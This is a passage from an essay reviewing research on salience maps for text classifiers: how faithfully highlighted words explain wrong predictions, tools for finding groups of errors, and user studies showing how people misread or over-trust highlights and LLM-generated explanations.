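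Simply comparing scores between correct and wrong predictions could be misleading, because models are often less confident when they are wrong. Suppose a two-class classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.98 for one review and 0.62 for another. If removing the highlighted words lowers both to 0.50, comprehensiveness is 0.48 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The words account for the classifier's whole preference in both reviews, but the second score is lower because that prediction started closer to 0.50.

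A fairer comparison would match errors with correct predictions of similar confidence, or compare the highlighted words with random words from the same text. It would also need many errors. If the highlighted words did better than random ones in 70% of 30 errors, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 320 errors, which a classifier with 94% accuracy would make in about 5,400 texts. One of the Twitter datasets used by Kariyappa and colleagues would have been more practical, since the model was only 68% accurate on it and probably made about 160 errors in 500 texts.

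In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) separate correct from wrong predictions, though they don't measure faithfulness. They trained RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on news sites and examined Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. They note that little research on harmful content has compared explanations of correct and wrong predictions. Their model was 94% accurate on 4,000 comments, but only 316 of these were toxic, so calling every comment harmless would have been 92% accurate. The model flagged 118 harmless comments and missed 120 toxic ones.

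The researchers found that when the classifier wrongly flagged a comment as toxic, the scores often concentrated on a single word, such as a political term or an insult. When it missed a toxic comment, the scores were weak and spread over many words. Both patterns make sense because a single harsh word can trigger a false alarm, and indirect abuse may contain no obvious cue.

However, the patterns come from selected examples, and the paper doesn't say how many of the 118 and 120 errors fit them. The Shapley values were also concentrated on a few words in comments that the model correctly called toxic, so a reader can't recognise a false alarm by its concentrated scores. To check for a difference, Dhara and Sheth could calculate the top word's share of the total score in every false alarm and every correctly flagged comment. They could also replace that word in both groups and compare how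 often the prediction changes.

The gold labels add some uncertainty. Each comment in the dataset has a toxicity score, and Dhara and Sheth treat 0.5 or more as toxic, so a comment at 0.49 counts as harmless. Their example of a false alarm is a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses", which some people would probably call toxic. In a case like this, the map may show what the model used to make a defensible decision.

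### From one error to a group

A developer usually wants to know whether an error is part of a pattern that more data or a different training method could correct. Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022), in *iSEA*, built a tool that searches for such patterns. They point out that LIT can find examples similar to a chosen one but leaves the user to work out what they have in common. Their tool instead starts with words and looks for groups of texts in which the model is often wrong:

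1. Mark each text in the test set as a correct or wrong prediction.
2. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the errors from the words in the texts, and keep the words that help. This usually leaves fewer than 500.
3. Calculate the error rate for texts that contain each word or a combination of words.
4. Show the groups that make up at least 5% of the data and have an error rate above the average, along with a test of statistical significance.

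The user can then see how the model treats the group's words. The tool takes the three highest-scored words in each text, records whether each word's Shapley value for a class is positive or negative, and adds up these counts across the group.

Yuan and colleagues show this with a published model that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The model had a high error rate on tweets containing "isis", and the Shapley values showed that the word usually pushed it towards "negative". Some of these tweets only passed on news about the group, so their gold label was "neutral". The training data ended in 2016 and contained few tweets with the word, and the test data were from 2017. A single map could have shown that "isis" supported a wrong prediction, but not that it did so in many tweets.

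The word that defines a group of examples may not cause the model's errors on them. In another case, a model trained on government documents did badly on pairs of travel sentences containing "island". Yuan and colleagues read the sentences and found that the model may have lacked the knowledge they required, such as that Milos isn't in Africa or that a botanical estate has many flowers. Only 15 training examples contained "island", but adding more wouldn't necessarily help.

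Yuan and colleagues accept that their rules don't reveal why the errors occur. Their two case studies follow imaginary users, and three engineers tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. Two of the engineers noticed possible mistakes in the gold labels of some groups. That is useful, but nobody tested whether the suspected causes of the errors were correct.

Searching through so many words also produces false patterns. If 500 words have nothing to do with the errors, about 25 will still pass a significance test at the 0.05 level. The second step makes this worse because it selects words that happen to predict the errors in the same data. A developer can avoid the problem by searching for groups in one half of the test set and measuring their error rates in the other.

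The 5% minimum excludes rare words. In a test set of 4,000 reviews, a word would have to appear in 200 of them, and "laughable" almost certainly doesn't. The tool lets the developer define the group of reviews containing "laughable" by hand, and that group should include the ones the model classified correctly. If "laughable" has a similar positive score in those too, its score doesn't explain why the model failed on only some of the group. The model may have failed on the reviews in which no other words were negative enough to outweigh "laughable".

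The developer can then make the same edit throughout the group. In the tweets, for example, they could replace "isis" with the name of an organisation that rarely provokes strong feelings. If the word causes the errors, the replacement should correct many of the neutral news items. Making the same replacement in correctly classified negative tweets would show how often the model's correct predictions depend on the word. Without this second test, a developer who tried to remove the association altogether might exchange one group of errors for another.

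## What do people conclude from highlighted words?

A salience map can be faithful and still mislead its reader. The reader has to judge each word's importance from its colour and then decide what this implies about the model. Experiments have found problems at both steps.

### Judging importance from colour

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English reviews each, with the words coloured in shades of red. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each review was to a sentiment model. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so the shade was the only indication of how important a word was supposed to be. They then estimated how other properties of the words and sentences affected the 7,500 ratings.

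Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so participants broadly understood the maps. But words of the same shade could get different ratings. Participants rated longer words as more important, possibly because the coloured area is larger, although the effect reversed beyond about eight letters. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings, and words in long sentences got lower ones. Ratings rose gradually as participants worked through the reviews.

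Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who rated words for a fact-checking model, and with 60 people who saw Integrated Gradients scores computed with LIT. The table shows which properties, besides colour, had a statistically significant effect on ratings.

| Property | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
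| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Number of sentences already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |

Word length was the only factor that affected readers' importance ratings in all three studies. A reader of PAIR's film review would therefore tend to rate "hampered" as more important than "her" even if both words had the same colour. The other effects are less certain, although the last study had only 3,000 ratings of ordinary coloured maps and could have missed small effects.

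Some participants openly put their own opinion ahead of the map's scores. One rated a red full stop only 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they saw no reason why it should matter. Readers who judge a map by its plausibility can end up discounting the scores that would show the model relying on a strange cue.

In the study with Integrated Gradients, Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies. One used the results of the first study to make a word's colour paler if people were likely to overrate the word and darker if they were likely to underrate it. The other replaced the colours with a bar chart that gave every word the same space.

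The bar chart removed the effect of word length, while the adjusted colours introduced a different distortion that was just as strong. The adjusted colours did remove the gradual rise in ratings, but this rise wasn't significant for ordinary colours in the same study, so there may have been little to correct. Most of the other effects remained with both remedies. The bar chart seems the better choice because it fixes a problem that appeared in every study and leaves the scores as they are, whereas adjusted colours can give two words with the same score different shades.

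### The influence of neighbouring words

People's ratings of a word also depend on the colours of the words next to it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a fact-checking model.

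When the scores were random, readers' ratings of a word's importance shifted towards the colour of the word to its left if the two formed a common phrase. For example, if "New" is dark and "York" is moderately coloured, readers tend to rate "York" as more important than its colour suggests. Neighbours that didn't form a phrase with the word had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a dark, unrelated one.

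The pattern differed for SHAP scores, where the right neighbour in a phrase could raise or lower the rating, depending on the colour of the word being rated. Jacovi and colleagues therefore treat their study as proof that neighbouring words can influence readers, and don't claim that the same effects occur in every setting. They question whether maps should keep showing scores word by word.

Reading "New York" as a unit may be sensible, because a model could well respond to the two words jointly. But word scores don't contain that joint effect, so a reader who mentally combines the two words' colours is guessing at it.

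### Predicting what a model will do

If a salience map helps people understand a model, they should get better at predicting its answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with film reviews and others with a table of personal data used to predict income. Each test measured how much the students improved after seeing explanations:

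- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its answers for new examples. They studied the same 16 again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
- In the counterfactual test, students saw a text, its gold label and the model's prediction, and guessed the prediction for an edited version. They then guessed again with an explanation of the original prediction.

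Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer.

Without explanations, students correctly predicted the model's answers for film reviews about 63% of the time. LIME scores raised this by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the study found no clear benefit for text but was too small to rule out a useful one. For the income data, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11 points.

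Hase and Bansal asked students to rate whether explanations from five methods, tested on film reviews, showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME received the highest average rating, 4.78 out of 7. Across all methods, however, they found no evidence that students predicted the system's output better with explanations they rated more highly. A developer therefore learns little about whether an explanation helps users by asking whether they like it.

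One of the counterfactual examples shows how someone can read the scores correctly and still mispredict the model's output. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME selected five words and added their weights, each smaller than 0.04, to a baseline of 0.91. A careful reader would conclude that none of the five mattered much. But the model switched to negative for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which replaces three of those words.

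LIME's weights estimate the effect of removing words, so they don't necessarily predict the effect of substituting "devoid". The edited sentence is also very unnatural English, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that no real review would use such wording. So the example is better evidence against using the map to predict the effects of replacing words than against the map itself.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

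People who use a model's advice need to know when to ignore it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help with this. Their 1,626 participants classified beer or book reviews, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the test questions.

For each kind of review, participants judged 50 examples with advice from a classifier that was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some saw the classifier's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw highlights on the words that LIME scored highest for the recommended class. On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlights. The highlights made no significant difference to overall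 accuracy on book reviews either.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects on beer reviews, where highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. On book reviews, however, highlights for the recommended class raised accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. The classifier was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set. With about 100 people in each group, the study measured responses to those eight reviews fairly well, but another eight might have given a different result.

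In a smaller pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both classes made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations. This makes sense, because a highlighted complaint in a mostly cheerful review gives the reader a reason to hesitate. But in the main study, highlighting both sides didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Better highlights didn't seem to help either, since phrases chosen by one of the researchers were no more helpful than LIME's, even though participants tended to find them more useful.

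Even when a developer already knows that a prediction is wrong, the highlights may lead them to believe a false account of how the model reached it.

### Data scientists and misleading charts

Technical training only partly protects people from misreading importance scores. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists examining a model that predicted income from a table of personal data. The participants used charts of importance scores, either from SHAP or from a simpler, more interpretable type of model. The researchers had hidden several problems in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model treated 38-year-olds as unusually likely to have high incomes.

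Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six issues but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools mainly because they were popular and publicly available.

In a survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw manipulated charts in which the least important features appeared the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others were, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. Some invented stories to make sense of the charts, including one who explained why a manipulated chart made "actual sense".

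The participants were more careful about drawing lessons from individual errors. When Kaur and colleagues asked the first group how to improve the model based on explanations for 20 misclassified people, eight of the 11 recognised that 20 cases were too few. These results come from charts of tabular data, so they don't show how often the same people would misread coloured text.

### Studies with large language models

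More recent studies mostly examine explanations that a language model writes itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Those who agreed with the model and trusted it more tended to notice fewer errors.

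*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw only one kind at a time. Someone reading a single salience map similarly has no other map of the same prediction to compare it with.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to salience maps by having language models highlight text. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the places in its answer where it uses them. A program turns the tags into matching colours. When people checked the answers under time pressure, highlights reduced the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognise correct answers, but also made them more likely to believe that wrong answers were right.

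This resembles the result for beer reviews, but here the model generates the highlights as part of its text. They are not computed from each word's effect on the answer, so the model could highlight a fact that had no influence on its answer, or omit one that did.

Highlighting can also help when it is based on a model's confidence rather than on word importance. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a lab study in which confidence highlights helped users catch errors. Unlike importance scores, which measure what affected the output, these highlights show readers where to be careful.

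People don't necessarily find highlighted words convincing. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, participants often called highlighted words confusing or arbitrary and preferred explanations in sentences. Highlights left them to work out why the words mattered.

The newer studies therefore support the older finding that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers. They add little evidence on whether computed importance scores help people see why a large language model made an error, because they tested other kinds of explanation or asked people what they preferred.

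### Stories about a known error

When the prediction and the gold label differ, a reader usually knows both before looking at the map, and can easily pick the highlighted word that best fits a story about the error. Suppose a Grad L2 Norm map highlights "funny" and "forgets" equally in the review "the jokes are funny, but the plot forgets them". If the model predicted "positive" and the gold label is "negative", the reader will probably say that "funny" misled the model. If the prediction and the label were reversed, the reader would probably blame "forgets" after seeing the same map, so the choice between the two words depends on the labels rather than the map.

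A map with signed scores leaves readers less freedom to interpret it, but often several words support the wrong class. The more words the map highlights, the easier it is to find one that seems to explain the error. If each highlighted word independently has a 30% chance of fitting some explanation, the chance that at least one of five will fit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, even if the highlights are random.

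This risk is an inference from related studies, because none of them compared readers who knew the gold label with readers who didn't. In the closest study, *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022), Rahimi and Jain showed 56 people ten reviews, each with a model's prediction and five highlighted words. The highlighted words were the five with the highest gradient scores in half of the reviews, and random words from outside the top five in the other half. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the predicted sentiment.

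Participants accepted the gradient highlights 80% of the time and the random ones 52% of the time. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people invent links between the highlighted words and the prediction, though they didn't test this. Some of the random words may also have expressed the right sentiment, in which case accepting them was reasonable. The researchers assumed that the model's predictions were correct, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a prediction they know is wrong.

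In the flipped-label study of dog images, participants judged models mainly by their wrong predictions rather than by the maps. This is another reason to think that knowing about an error can outweigh the map. A direct test would show everyone the same text, prediction and map, but tell half that the prediction was right and half that it was wrong. Each person would then name the word that influenced the model most. If the two groups chose different words, the supposed error must have affected how they read the map. What-if edits could then show which group was closer to the truth.

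Having several people check the gold label before anyone looks at the map keeps the map from biasing that check, though knowing the label can still influence how they read the map.

### Can highlights still suggest good hypotheses?

Highlighted words can be useful even if they sometimes suggest a wrong explanation, because a developer can catch the mistake by editing the text a few times and running the model again. None of the experiments with highlighted reviews allowed this, so their results show how well people do with the highlights alone.

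The 11-point gain that Hase and Bansal found for LIME is the best evidence that importance scores can teach people something about a model. Finding the hidden problem with age 38 is closer to debugging. One data scientist accepted a chart without knowing why, but the same kind of chart made four others suspicious, and they could have confirmed the fault by checking the data. However, both results come from tabular data rather than text, and the age chart combined many predictions.

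For text, the evidence is weaker. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 17 people reported using explanations to check the classifier's reasoning. One wrote that the classifier, named Marvin, sometimes focused on the wrong points, which "made me cautious when taking Marvin's advice". Bansal and colleagues suggest that the better results on mistakes in book reviews may only show that participants learned to ignore the classifier, since most of those mistakes were obvious to people.

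Whether a map saves time also depends on the length of the text. In a short review, a developer can test every word and hardly needs a map. In a prompt of several thousand words, a map that points to the right paragraph could save hours of reading, as it may have done for the developer who found the faulty onion soup example. A fair test would give two groups of developers the same long prompts with known faults and let both edit the text, but show the maps to only one group. It would then compare how long each group took to find the faults and how many false explanations each accepted.
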